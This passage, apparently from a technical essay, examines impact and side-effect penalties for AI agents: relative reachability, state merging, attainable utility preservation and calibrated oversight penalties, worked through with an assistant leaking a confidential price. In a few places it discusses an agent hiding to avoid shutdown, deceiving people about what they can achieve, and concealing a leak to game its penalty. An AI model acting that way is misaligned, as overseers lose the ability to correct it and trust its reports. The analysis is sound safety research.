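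For example, suppose an assistant has three actions (do nothing, switch on a lamp, send the email) and a run lasts three steps. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 histories. If the assistant does nothing at the first step, it can still reach 13 of them, counting the one it is in. Switching on the lamp or sending the email makes all 13 unreachable, so each gets a penalty of 13/40. Discounting changes the size of the penalty, but it stays the same for both actions, because the action taken doesn't affect how quickly the agent could have reached anything from the baseline. If chance plays a part, the history must also include chance events, and then two separate simulations of doing nothing can diverge.

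Predicting a client's trust requires a record of the assistant's conduct, but a full record makes every act look equally irreversible.

### What a clock does

Adding a clock to the description has a milder effect. A state is now a pair such as (A, 9:00), and at 9:01 no action can return the agent to that state. A penalty for being unable to return to the start is then always at its maximum, so it can't influence the choice between actions. Krakovna and colleagues found the same effect in their sushi world, where the agent could never get back to the starting state. The unreachability penalty with the starting-state baseline stayed at 1, and the agent behaved much as it did without a penalty.

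Methods that look for an exact return to an earlier state also fail. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), an agent estimates from experience how reversible each action is. It notes the state before the action and records a 1 if it meets that state again within K steps, or a 0 if it doesn't. If the state included a clock, the agent would record only 0s, even for doing nothing.

Comparing the outcome with inaction solves most of the problem, because the clock also advances in the baseline. Suppose the clock runs from 9:00 to 9:09, which makes 30 states, and the assistant sends the email in the first minute. The baseline is (A, 9:01) and the actual state is (B, 9:01). Neither can reach any state at 9:00, so those states add nothing to the penalty. Sending the email makes A unreachable at each of the nine remaining times, for a penalty of 9/30, or 0.30. Doing nothing has a penalty of 0.

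The average still includes moments that have passed, which lowers the penalty for acting late. If the assistant sends the email in the last minute, it loses only (A, 9:09) and the penalty is 1/30, although the client learns the same price. Averaging only over states from the present onwards corrects this and gives a penalty of exactly 1/3 whenever the assistant sends the email. The clock still has a small effect in the mailbox description, where the penalty for sending in the first minute is 1/18 instead of 0 because a later recall can't restore an empty inbox at 9:01.

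### Two rules for merging states

When a designer merges states, someone has to decide which transitions the merged state has. We can see the effect of this choice by leaving probabilities aside and adding a fourth state, U, where the message is in the inbox but the client hasn't opened it. Recalling the message leads from U to A, which is a true return, and from B to C. A designer who ignores whether the client has opened the message merges U and B into one state, "in the inbox".

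Program verification has two standard rules for this, which *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) calls may and must. Under the may rule, a merged state has every transition that any of its members has. Since U leads to A, "in the inbox" does too, which is wrong for B. Under the must rule, as *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) defines it, a merged state has a transition only if every member has one into the same merged state. Since B doesn't lead to A, "in the inbox" doesn't either, which is wrong for U.

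Each rule comes with a guarantee. Under the may rule, any real route is still a route after each state on it is replaced by the merged state that contains it, because the rule allows every resulting step. So if the merged model has no way back, there really is none. However, the merged model can show a way back where none exists.

Under the must rule, the agent can follow any route in the merged model, because every member of each merged state on the route has a step to some member of the next. However, the merged model can show a false loss, as it does for U. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* gives a small example in which the description records only whether a number x is at least 0. The merged model contains no guaranteed transition to the negative numbers, although running the program makes x negative.

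The must rule doesn't protect against a target that is too coarse. If the designer merges A and C into "no message in the inbox", B leads to that state even under the must rule, because recalling the message leads to C. In C the client knows the price, but this difference from A is lost under either rule because the two states have been merged.

A robotics experiment includes two outcomes that a coarse description would merge. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table without anyone resetting the scene. As they moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 0.10 to 0.95. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no runs ended irrecoverably. If the state records only whether an object is on the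 table, a fall to the floor and a fall onto the shelf lead to the same state. The may rule would then count both falls as recoverable, and the must rule would count neither.

The may rule is too generous to be much use when the detailed states are physical. A pendulum that has stopped swinging in air doesn't start again by itself. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trace this irreversibility to the description, which leaves out the microscopic processes behind friction. The laws of mechanics also work in reverse, so a tiny fraction of the arrangements of air molecules around a resting pendulum would set it swinging. Those few arrangements are enough for the may rule to count the stopping of the pendulum as reversible.

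### Averages follow neither rule

Relative reachability has neither guarantee. Merging the ten variants of C raises the penalty from 1/12 to 1/3, and merging the ten variants of A lowers it from 5/6 to 1/3. The variants in each group have the same routes, so the may and must rules give the same result for them. The penalty changes only because merging reduces the number of states.

Comparison with a baseline causes another problem, even without an average. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor outside a locked office that it can't unlock, then takes a one-way lift to the basement. It couldn't reach the office before the trip, so it hasn't lost access to it. But if the designer merges "corridor, office locked" with "corridor, office unlocked", the merged state has a route to the office under the may rule, and the agent seems to have lost access it never had. The guarantee that merging creates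 no losses covers routes from the present state, but not the difference between two states' routes.

Reinforcement learners usually need transition probabilities, including for merged states. The usual method, described in lecture slides by Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin, is to assign each member of the merged state a weight and average the members' transition probabilities. Suppose a tenth of the messages in inboxes are unread when the assistant recalls them. Recalling a message from the merged state "in the inbox" then leads to A with probability 0.1 and to C with probability 0.9, and from C the assistant can send the message again.

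This model implies that the assistant can make the client forget the price. Each round of resending and recalling has a 10 per cent chance of reaching A, so 22 rounds succeed with a probability of about 90 per cent, and the undiscounted reachability of A is 1. In fact, every round after a failed one starts with a client who has read the message, so the chance is zero. The merged model is no longer a Markov decision process, because it omits whether the client has already read the message, which affects what happens next. A reachability calculation maximises over policies, so its result is especially likely to depend on an error like this.

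### Rounding a recoverable set

Recoverable sets involve no averaging, so the two rules work better for them. A merged state may lie partly inside a set and partly outside it. *Interface Building for Software by Modular Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (2010) gives two ways to approximate the set. The larger version includes every merged state with at least one member in the set, and the smaller version includes only merged states that lie wholly inside it. If the two versions are the same, the description is precise for that set.

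A cautious designer uses the larger version of the failure set F and the smaller version of the target set T. A merged state then counts as recoverable only if the backup policy takes every member to a merged state in T, passing only through merged states outside F. Everything the designer accepts is recoverable, because the test covers every member. A designer who makes the opposite choices, and accepts a merged state if any member can recover, will miss no recoverable state but will accept some that are not recoverable.

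The drone from earlier needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If the description gives its speed only as "between 8 and 12" metres per second, it could need anywhere from 6.4 to 14.4 metres. It counts as recoverable under the cautious rule if it has at least 14.4 metres to stop in, and under the generous rule if it has at least 6.4. Between those distances, the description is too coarse to determine whether the drone can stop in time. Three-valued methods like the one in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* have a third truth value for such cases.

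Cautious rounding works poorly for the email. Suppose F contains every state in which the client knows the price, but the description covers only the mailbox. The merged state "no message in the inbox" includes C, and "in the inbox" includes B, so both count as failures. Nothing is recoverable, and the assistant has failed before it does anything. Generous rounding counts neither merged state as a failure. To round F either way, the designer must also know that "no message in the inbox" includes a case where the client knows the price, a fact the description leaves out.

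### When merging is harmless

The may and must rules agree if the members of each merged state behave alike. Bisimulation defines "alike" precisely. Two states can share a merged state only if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of moving to each merged state. Every member of a merged state can then reach the same merged states, and the client in the example above can't be made to forget. *Bisimulations*, a set of lecture slides, also describes an inverse variant that preserves which states a system can reach.

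Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm for finding such a description. It first groups states using only the distinctions the designer cares about, then splits the groups until all the states in each one behave alike. The result is the coarsest description that meets this condition and keeps the original distinctions.

Suppose the designer starts by distinguishing only whether the client knows the price, which puts A and U on one side and B and C on the other. If the assistant does nothing, A stays as it is, but in U the client may open the message, so the algorithm separates A from U. B and C stay together because the client knows the price whatever happens next. The resulting description tracks the contents of the inbox only until the client reads the message. If the designer starts with the contents of the inbox instead, A and C begin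 together, and so do U and B. Sending has the same effect from A as from C, and recalling has the same effect from U as from B, so the algorithm splits nothing, and the description never includes the client's knowledge. Bisimulation preserves reachability between the merged states, but which states are merged still depends on the starting distinctions.

Looser kinds of merging are possible too. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged five of them in a hierarchy, which the same three researchers summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From finest to coarsest, each merges states only if they share:

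- the same rewards and probabilities of moving to each merged state (model irrelevance);
- the same expected return for every action under every policy;
- the same expected return for every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the same best action, with the same expected return;
- the same best action.

Hanna's slides treat model irrelevance as another name for bisimulation, but *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes the two and finds that bisimulation can be coarser.

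Only the first kind is about transitions, but the next three can also preserve reachability if the reward is right. The reachability of y is the highest expected return an agent can get when its reward is 1 for arriving at y and 0 otherwise, so merging that preserves optimal returns for this reward also preserves the reachability of y. The last kind doesn't preserve reachability even with this reward, because two states can have the same best action and very different chances of success. With an ordinary task reward, the middle three don't guarantee it either. For example, if the assistant is rewarded only for sending mail, its returns are the same whether or not the client knows the price.

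Relative reachability depends on the reachability of *every* state, which leaves little room for merging. With γ below 1, R(x; y) is 1 only when x and y are the same state, so no two states can merge. With γ equal to 1, states can merge if the agent can move between them in both directions with certainty, because every other state is then equally reachable from each of them. In the email example, all variants of B and C then form one group and all variants of A another. Counting groups instead of states gives a penalty of 1/2 however many apologies and folders there are. But this works only for variants the agent can switch between. If the state includes a clock, no two states are reachable from each other, so every group has one member and the penalty returns to 0.30.

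### Checking needs the detailed model

Checking whether two detailed states behave alike requires knowing how each behaves. Jong and Stone note in a talk on state abstraction that merging states by shared one-step behaviour "requires the true model of the environment". A survey, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), likewise assigns criteria such as bisimulation to planning, where the model is available. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives the corresponding test in logic, which takes a detailed theory, a coarse theory and a mapping between them as inputs, but the client who has read a price has only the coarse theory.

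REVERSAL-BENCH illustrates the value of a detailed model. To label a state as recoverable or not, Shaik and Venkataraman save the simulator's complete state, including velocities and contacts, try recovery routines, and then restore the saved state exactly. They labelled 44.9 million transitions this way and classed 28.3 per cent as irreversible. They call their labels a lower bound on irreversibility, but the true share may be lower, because a search that finds no way back doesn't prove there is none. Nobody can use this method to test different apologies to a client, because the client's state of mind can't be saved and restored. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that even for robots, judging reversibility takes a working knowledge of physics that standard reinforcement learners don't have.

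A complete model wouldn't remove every difficulty. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that exact merging achieves nothing where no two situations are exactly alike, which is surely true of clients. They study approximate merging instead. But Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the smallest model equivalent within a given tolerance is NP-hard, even with a full table of the original, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Dean and Givan's exact algorithm can work without listing every state, but it still needs the variables and a model of how each action changes them.

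### Weights, distances and features

Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state a weight. If all the weights add up to 1, the penalty for sending is the total weight of the states lost. This solves the problem of the ten apologies if the designer gives C a weight of 1/3 and divides it among the variants. But then the penalty is just the weight of A, so whoever chooses the weights has already decided how bad sending is. The weights can be learned from human feedback only if people can judge the states the agent shows them. No weights help with the mailbox description, because it treats A and C as one state and sending loses nothing.

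In an appendix, the same researchers use a distance δ instead of an exact test of whether a state has been reached. Reaching a state at distance δ from the target counts as e^(−δ) of a full return. After sending, the best the assistant can do is reach C. If the distance from C to A is 0, that counts as a full return and the penalty is 0, as with the mailbox alone. If the distance is infinite, the penalty is 1/3, as with three separate states. A distance of 1 gives a penalty of about 0.21. This improves on having to choose between "same" and "different", but someone still has to decide how far a client who knows the price is from one who doesn't. A learned encoder that discards the client's knowledge sets that distance to 0 without anyone having chosen that value.

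A third remedy describes the state by features and counts how many of them the agent can't restore, as in the average over vases. If the features for the email are "inbox" and "client's knowledge", the agent can't restore one of the two, so the average is 0.5. Adding nine more facts about the mailbox, all restorable, lowers the average to 1/11. Adding "the price is in the client's notes" and "the client's manager knows it" to the original two instead raises it to 3/4, because the agent can't restore either. Taking the sum instead of the average keeps restorable features from diluting the score, but it still double counts overlapping features.

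Counting features one at a time can also miss a loss. In the Box environment, after pushing the box to the right, the agent can restore the box's position or return to its own starting square, but it can't do both. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, by Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, describes an algorithm that works out which values of the variables an agent can reach and which combinations of up to K values can be ruled out. The algorithm would miss the problem with the box at K = 1 but could find it at K = 2. A larger K gives a more complete answer but takes more computing. The method needs a known initial state, a list of variables and a model of each action's effect on each variable.

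Krakovna and colleagues discuss two earlier proposals that penalise side effects through features. In one, the agent may change some features freely but has to ask a supervisor about others. In the other, the agent assumes that people have already arranged the starting state as they like it. Krakovna and colleagues call both proposals promising but not general, because both rely on features that someone has defined.

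An agent might instead learn from earlier problems which features to keep. Walsh, Li and Littman's algorithm solves a sample of problems, finds the features that matter in each, and keeps any that matter in at least one. In their example, a state has four features: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the best return from every action requires both coordinates and the colour, while preserving only the best action and its return requires just the coordinates. If it preserves only the best action, the algorithm keeps one coordinate, and planning with that alone gives a worse policy. Their guarantees assume a large sample, and they warn that the chosen features may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new problem is rare. If someone had listed what the client knows as a feature, an assistant that had practised only on emails without secrets would drop it as irrelevant.

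## Can a measure avoid the choice of state by counting goals instead?

Measures that use weights, distances or features require someone to decide which differences between states matter. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalizes an act according to how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals, regardless of how much it changes the state of the world. Alexander Turner, who proposed AUP in 2018, argued that it therefore needs no ontology, meaning no prior account of the kinds of things the world contains.

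### How AUP works

The standard definition comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent learns about but doesn't pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself to that goal. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing:

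penalty(s, a) = the sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

These values have no natural unit, so the definition divides the penalty by a scale, which is the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing) over all goals. The agent then maximises

task reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where the designer sets the weight λ.

Suppose the assistant that is about to email the confidential price has three auxiliary goals. The value of keeping a tidy inbox is 10 whether or not the assistant sends the email. Sending it lowers the value of selling at a high price from 20 to 12, and raises the value of keeping up a lively correspondence from 10 to 14 because the client has something to reply to. The penalty is 0 + 8 + 4 = 12 and the scale is 40, so with λ = 1 the assistant loses 0.3 of its reward.

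The rise adds as much to the penalty as a fall of the same size. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that expects people to switch it off could improve its prospects for almost every goal by hiding. If only losses counted, it could hide without penalty.

Relative reachability is nearly a special case of counting goals. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a designer can supply one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and count only the losses. If the agent can't collect the same reward twice, the result is relative reachability.

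Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, including the one where a box can end up stuck in a corner. Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random score between 0 and 1, so nobody had designed a goal about boxes. Five such goals were enough to protect the box. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, an act that ruins the agent's ability to do what its designers really wanted will usually also reduce its ability to achieve a few random goals.

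But a goal that scores every state still needs a list of states. Take the email model again, with its states A (unsent), B (read) and C (recalled). A patient agent with a random goal will go to the best-scoring state it can reach and stay there. The highest of n random scores is n/(n + 1) on average. From A the agent can reach all three states, for an average of 3/4. After sending it can reach only two, for an average of 2/3. The loss is 1/12, and dividing it by the scale of 3/4 gives a penalty of 1/9. The other descriptions of the same email give different results:

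| Description | Relative reachability | AUP with random goals over states |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Mailbox contents only | 0 | 0 |
| C split into ten variants | 1/12 ≈ 0.08 | 1/144 ≈ 0.007 |
| A split into ten variants | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 | 5/18 ≈ 0.28 |

AUP does worse here than relative reachability, the measure it generalises. AUP's largest penalty is 40 times its smallest non-zero penalty, while the ratio for relative reachability is 10.

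### Goals over observations

Turner answers that AUP scores states in the grid worlds only because the agent there observes the whole state. In his original proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a goal scores the history of the agent's actions and observations. An observation is whatever the agent's sensors or software return, such as a camera image or the text of a web page. One goal might be to see as many blue pixels as possible.

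Turner argued that to use relative reachability outside a grid, an agent would have to infer the state of the world from its observations, work out which other states it could reach, and decide how much the differences between them matter. AUP needs only a model that predicts observations from actions. In the proposal, Turner lists properties that a good measure should have and ticks both "value-agnostic" (it needs no information about human values) and "representation-agnostic" (it doesn't depend on an ontology). A tick can mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true", and Turner asserts these two properties without proof.

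Turner uses power to explain how goals about pixels could protect things people care about. Nearly every goal becomes easier with more resources and harder after a shutdown, so the content of the goals may hardly matter. He even suggested that a single goal might be enough, with a reward of 1 as long as the agent is switched on. He regards impact as a change in what *people* can achieve, and uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in because people's are harder to formalise.

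In an online discussion of the proposal, Turner illustrated its difference from relative reachability with an example. An agent in a room can either paint part of a wall yellow or ravage its surroundings. This is its only chance to paint the wall, and it knows no way of removing the paint soon enough to matter. It could also ravage its surroundings at any later time.

Suppose the surroundings have ten possible conditions, six intact and four ravaged, and the wall is either painted or unpainted, which makes twenty states. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach the ten states with an unpainted wall, including the ravaged ones. Painting the wall makes all ten unreachable, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. If the agent ravages the surroundings instead, it can still reach the four ravaged states and loses the six intact ones, for a penalty of 0.3. The measure therefore penalizes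 painting the wall more than ravaging the surroundings.

AUP with goals over pixels avoids this problem. An agent whose goal is to avoid seeing yellow can look at another wall, so it can still achieve that goal almost as well. Badly damaging the surroundings reduces the agent's ability to achieve its goals more, because many goals depend on something in those surroundings.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that AUP would give the painted wall a much lower penalty. He attributed this to goals usually depending on only a few aspects of the state, and thought relative reachability could get the same benefit by using features. Suppose one feature is the wall's colour and another is the condition of the surroundings, with twelve possible values in total. Painting loses one value and ravaging loses six, so the penalties are about 0.08 and 0.5. Shah also thought that Turner's argument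 about power would apply equally to a version of relative reachability that penalised gains as well as losses. If he is right, AUP's advantage in this example comes from leaving out aspects of the state, and a designer still has to decide which to leave out when choosing goals instead of features.

### Green and blue vases

In the same discussion, Victoria Krakovna asked what it would mean for a measure to be independent of how the world is described. It can't mean that every description gives the same penalty. A description that treats the whole world as a single state gives a penalty of 0, so every other description would have to give 0 too.

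She therefore considered only descriptions that separate any two situations with different values under the true reward, which captures everything people want from the agent. The coarsest of these descriptions separates only those situations. If people want a vase in the room and don't care about its colour, the coarsest description has two states, "vase" and "no vase".

AUP passes her test if its goals are defined on that coarsest description. A goal that rewards having a vase gives green and blue vases the same score, so splitting "vase" by colour later doesn't change the penalty. But if the designer starts with green and blue vases as separate states and draws random goals, some goals will score green vases higher, and the penalty will be different.

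For example, suppose an agent can paint a green vase blue but can't restore the green, and can break a vase of either colour. On the coarsest description, painting the vase has a penalty of 0. On the finer one, the agent can reach three states before painting (green, blue and broken) and only two afterwards. This has the same structure as the email example, so the penalty is again 1/9. People care about the leaked price and not about the vase's colour, but the formula can't reflect this.

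Krakovna found that relative reachability does no worse if it measures the reachability of sets of states. A designer who adds colours to the description can then replace "vase" with the set "green vase or blue vase" and keep the penalty the same. So both measures depend on the description unless someone first finds the coarsest one that keeps every distinction relevant to the true reward.

Defining goals over observations doesn't remove this condition, because the agent's sensors already determine which situations it can tell apart. For example, a camera picks up differences in vase colour that nobody cares about, but a view of the mailbox looks the same whether or not the client knows the price.

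### A goal from a compressed picture

The first large test of AUP used SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game and noted that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife levels with billions.

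The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The levels also contained green patterns that the agent could easily destroy without affecting its reward. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of a run with those that would have been there without the agent.

Random goals over the full image would have taken far too much experience to learn, so Turner and colleagues made a simpler one. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. They used the images it collected to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The autoencoder compressed each image to a single number, and raising that number was the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how high it could raise the number, then trained on its task with a penalty for changing its ability to raise it.

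They also tried a variant without an autoencoder, where the number came from applying random weights to a shrunken image. This table gives the side effects of both versions as a share of those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Goal from the autoencoder | Goal from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | no figure, but about as many as another type of agent without a penalty |
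| Remove red cells | about 75% | about 100% |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | slightly more than with the autoencoder |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |

In the last task the AUP agent also earned 11 per cent more reward than the unpenalised agent, although in the third it earned less. An agent with a much cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks. But it earned less reward, and when new cells appeared at random it usually earned nothing.

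These results are good evidence that AUP can reduce damage without anyone naming what to protect, but they count against the claim that AUP doesn't depend on a representation. Both versions used goals over observations and neither used human values, yet the version with the autoencoder did better in every task with a clear comparison. Turner and colleagues suggested that the autoencoder may give the goal more structure. When they let it keep more than one number per image, side effects mostly increased, perhaps because those goals were harder to learn. Using four or eight goals instead of one also gave poor results, which surprised them because more goals had helped in the grid worlds.

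An appendix proves that AUP penalises easily reversible acts only lightly. If the agent can move between the old and new states in at most ten steps each way, no goal's value can change by more than 1 − γ¹⁰ of its maximum. With the experiment's γ of 0.97, that is about 26 per cent. But the proof requires the agent to return to exactly the same state, so it gives no guarantee in an open world, where exact states almost never recur.

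Turner and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable settings, and that an agent's distant effects might not show up in its auxiliary values. Both problems arise when an agent emails clients, whereas the green cells were visible on the grid.

### A bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argued that no measure of impact can do without some information about human preferences. In his thought experiment, a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking in a bucket of water that stands in front of it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. Whether the kick is reversible depends on what people care about:

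- If they care only about the quantity of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool.
- If they care about the salts, perhaps because an industrial process needs that exact balance, the robot can restore the water only with a lot of difficult work.
- If they care about the molecules, the kick is completely irreversible. Armstrong's example is water from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died.

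Turner replied that an AUP agent would walk around the bucket, since kicking it would affect most goals and there is no real risk in leaving it alone. Armstrong answered that this can't be a general policy, because nearly every act does irreparable harm to some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such acts would never do anything. Sometimes people don't care about the water and need the robot to take the shorter route. The robot has to tell when kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required, and only human preferences distinguish these cases.

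Krakovna connected this with her condition about descriptions. A measure that uses no information about human values has no access to the true reward, so nobody can guarantee that its description distinguishes everything the true reward does. It may give the same penalty for a bucket that matters and one that doesn't. Turner called this a very cogent summary but saw a deeper disagreement about what such a measure is for. He wanted AUP to stop an agent from taking power away from people, which doesn't require it to recognise precious water. He added that AUP "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". If so, AUP may achieve what he wanted without helping to decide what an agent can undo.

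Other participants in the exchange tried to distinguish the buckets with little or no information about preferences. Michael Cohen pointed out that, for most goals, a new bucket with the same salts is as good as the old one. Losing the water therefore lowers the value of those goals by roughly the cost of recreating it, so an expensive mixture gets a larger penalty than pool water without anyone having to explain why. Cohen was unsure whether AUP really works this way. Even if it does, his argument covers only the industrial water. The bath water cannot be recreated, but so few goals depend on it that losing it would hardly affect the total.

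Donald Hobson proposed judging the water by its predictable consequences. His robot has an hour to act and an hour to reverse the act. We then compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, using only quantities that are good for predicting the future. The total energy of a group of planets qualifies because it stays informative for a long time, but a scrambled code computed from the position of every object does not, because it barely helps predict the situation a second later. If water with the wrong salts will make a nuclear reactor explode, the explosion changes many of these predictive quantities, so the robot must leave the bucket alone. The robot can kick the bucket if someone is about to empty it into the pool anyway.

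Armstrong objected that people's idea of "the same" doesn't follow such quantities. Someone who just needs a liquid, whatever it is, will accept purple-tinted alcohol, while the widow will accept no substitute. Hobson's test also has trouble with losses that nobody discovers. If the robot refills the bucket and the widow never finds out, little that anyone could predict will change, but she has still lost what she wanted to keep.

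Krakovna's answer was to use weights. If the robot has to put out a fire on the other side of the pool, the designer can give the penalty a low weight compared with the task. If the water is valuable in itself, the designer can give more weight to certain states or goals. She thought an agent could infer some of these weights from the state of its surroundings when it arrives. For instance, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to break it. This might work quite well for a confidential price, since someone who stores a file in a restricted folder probably wants few people to read it, but it works less well for a bucket of bath water that looks like any other bucket.

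By the end, Krakovna and Armstrong agreed on the main point. Krakovna said that impact measures may use human preferences as long as they need less information than learning all human values would. Armstrong said they need "some but not all" of human preferences. He thought some would be enough because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact.

How much an agent must understand to measure its impact remains disputed. Later in 2019, Turner argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, partly from how people react when their picture of the world changes, that impact isn't primarily about the state of the world. Commenting on the post, riceissa worried that an agent would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to judge its impact on people. Matthew Barnett replied that auxiliary goals can probably be less accurate than the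 goal an agent maximises, because a small error in the main goal might be catastrophic, whereas one in an auxiliary goal should only make a penalty somewhat too high or too low.

Barnett's reply is convincing for errors of degree but less convincing for omissions. If a breach of confidentiality affects none of the auxiliary goals, its penalty is 0, even if the goals accurately measure everything else.

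### A secret that others now know

The assistant can see its mailbox but not what the client knows. If all its auxiliary goals concern its own observations, the leaked price can affect the penalty only by changing what the assistant expects to see later.

Suppose the client would have offered at least 90 thousand dollars with a probability of 0.5, and the leak lowers this to 0.1. A goal that gives a reward of 1 when such an offer arrives loses 0.4 in value. Suppose also that the assistant has twenty goals, each with a value of 0.5 without the leak, and that the other nineteen concern things the leak doesn't affect, like newsletters. The scale is then the total value of all twenty, which is 10, and the penalty is 0.4/10 = 0.04. So AUP can penalize leaking a secret, but only if the assistant's model predicts the lower offer, the offer would reach the assistant's own mailbox within the period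 it looks ahead, and one of its goals depends on offers. A leaked diagnosis would probably not meet these conditions, because a hospital's scheduling assistant would never see it if the patient lost a job as a result.

Random goals over pixels don't help. They gave the painted wall a low penalty because the agent could still find the rewarded colours elsewhere. Leaking a secret also gets a low penalty, because the agent can still find those colours afterwards.

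*Towards a New Impact Measure* partly concedes this. It expects that near-term agents will need goals "directly relating to the environmental factors they should be cognizant of". For a robot on a factory floor, Turner suggested goals moderately related to cleaning and stacking pallets. An office assistant would presumably need goals related to prices, contracts and confidentiality. Such goals are much easier to write than a list of states, and the designer wouldn't have to list every effect or say which are bad. But they protect only what someone thought to include, or what happens to affect the goals that were included.

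The leak makes it harder for the firm to get a good price, so measuring the firm's abilities instead of the assistant's might capture the harm. But John Wentworth pointed out, in a comment on Turner's later post, that people's goals are about the world as they picture it. Someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. An agent that preserves what people *believe* they can achieve has a reason to deceive them. If it should instead preserve what they can really achieve, someone has to define what that means when their picture is wrong. Turner agreed that this was a problem and gave the example of an AI that distracts a driver who is about to notice a cliff. Similarly, the leak doesn't change the firm's estimate of its bargaining position until the firm learns of it.

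Hiding a leak can also lower the assistant's penalty when the goals are its own. If the firm would respond to the leak by restricting the assistant, hiding it preserves the assistant's abilities. The 2018 proposal lists concealment among several known ways to game AUP. It suggests penalising any action that doesn't advance the agent's main task, which might penalise an assistant for deleting a log. It wouldn't penalise one for failing to report the leak, because staying silent counts as doing nothing, which always has a penalty of 0.

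### Goals that someone chose

Some work from 2025 and 2026 keeps AUP's comparison with inaction but drops its random goals. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses an agent's value estimates for states in situations it imagines, and penalises only negative effects. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for harming that team reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 per cent of favours instead of 77.5. The experimenters specified in advance who might be harmed, which is the kind of information Turner hoped to do without.

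The closest successor to AUP is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). They point out that AUP requires learning an optimal value for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to set λ, and offers no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the optimal values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number. For each overseer, they take the difference between its score for the proposed action and its score for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these differences.

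An overseer can read the draft email, so it can object to the leak even if the consequences would never reach the assistant. Suppose three overseers rate the email 0.9 for disclosure, 0.1 for cost and 0.2 for exceeding instructions, and rate doing nothing 0, 0 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If sending is worth 2 to the assistant and doing nothing is worth 0, it sends the email when λ is 1 but not when λ is 2.

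The formula doesn't count states, but it still depends on a choice of description, which now lies in what the overseers look for. If nobody has asked them about disclosure and none of them objects to it unprompted, the email passes.

After each action, the system adds η(loss − α) to λ, where the loss is the harm it observes on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to offset one fully harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below α under mild conditions, without assumptions about which situations come up. In their experiments on a modified set of programming tasks and on text games that record ethical violations, the actual rates came close to the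 targets.

This guarantee is useful for frequent, visible mistakes. But it only limits an average, and an average of one leak in twenty emails may be far too many if the leaks can't be undone. The adjustment also depends on someone noticing the harm. If nobody discovers that the client read the price, the system records a loss of 0 and lowers λ, which makes the next leak slightly more likely.

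## Can recoverability be defined by the cost of repair or by how long a difference lasts?

People who have never heard of a state space still judge whether something can be undone, usually by estimating what it would cost to repair or how soon it will stop mattering. Researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, have turned both kinds of estimate into definitions. At first sight, neither definition requires a list of the states the world can be in.

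### What it costs to go back

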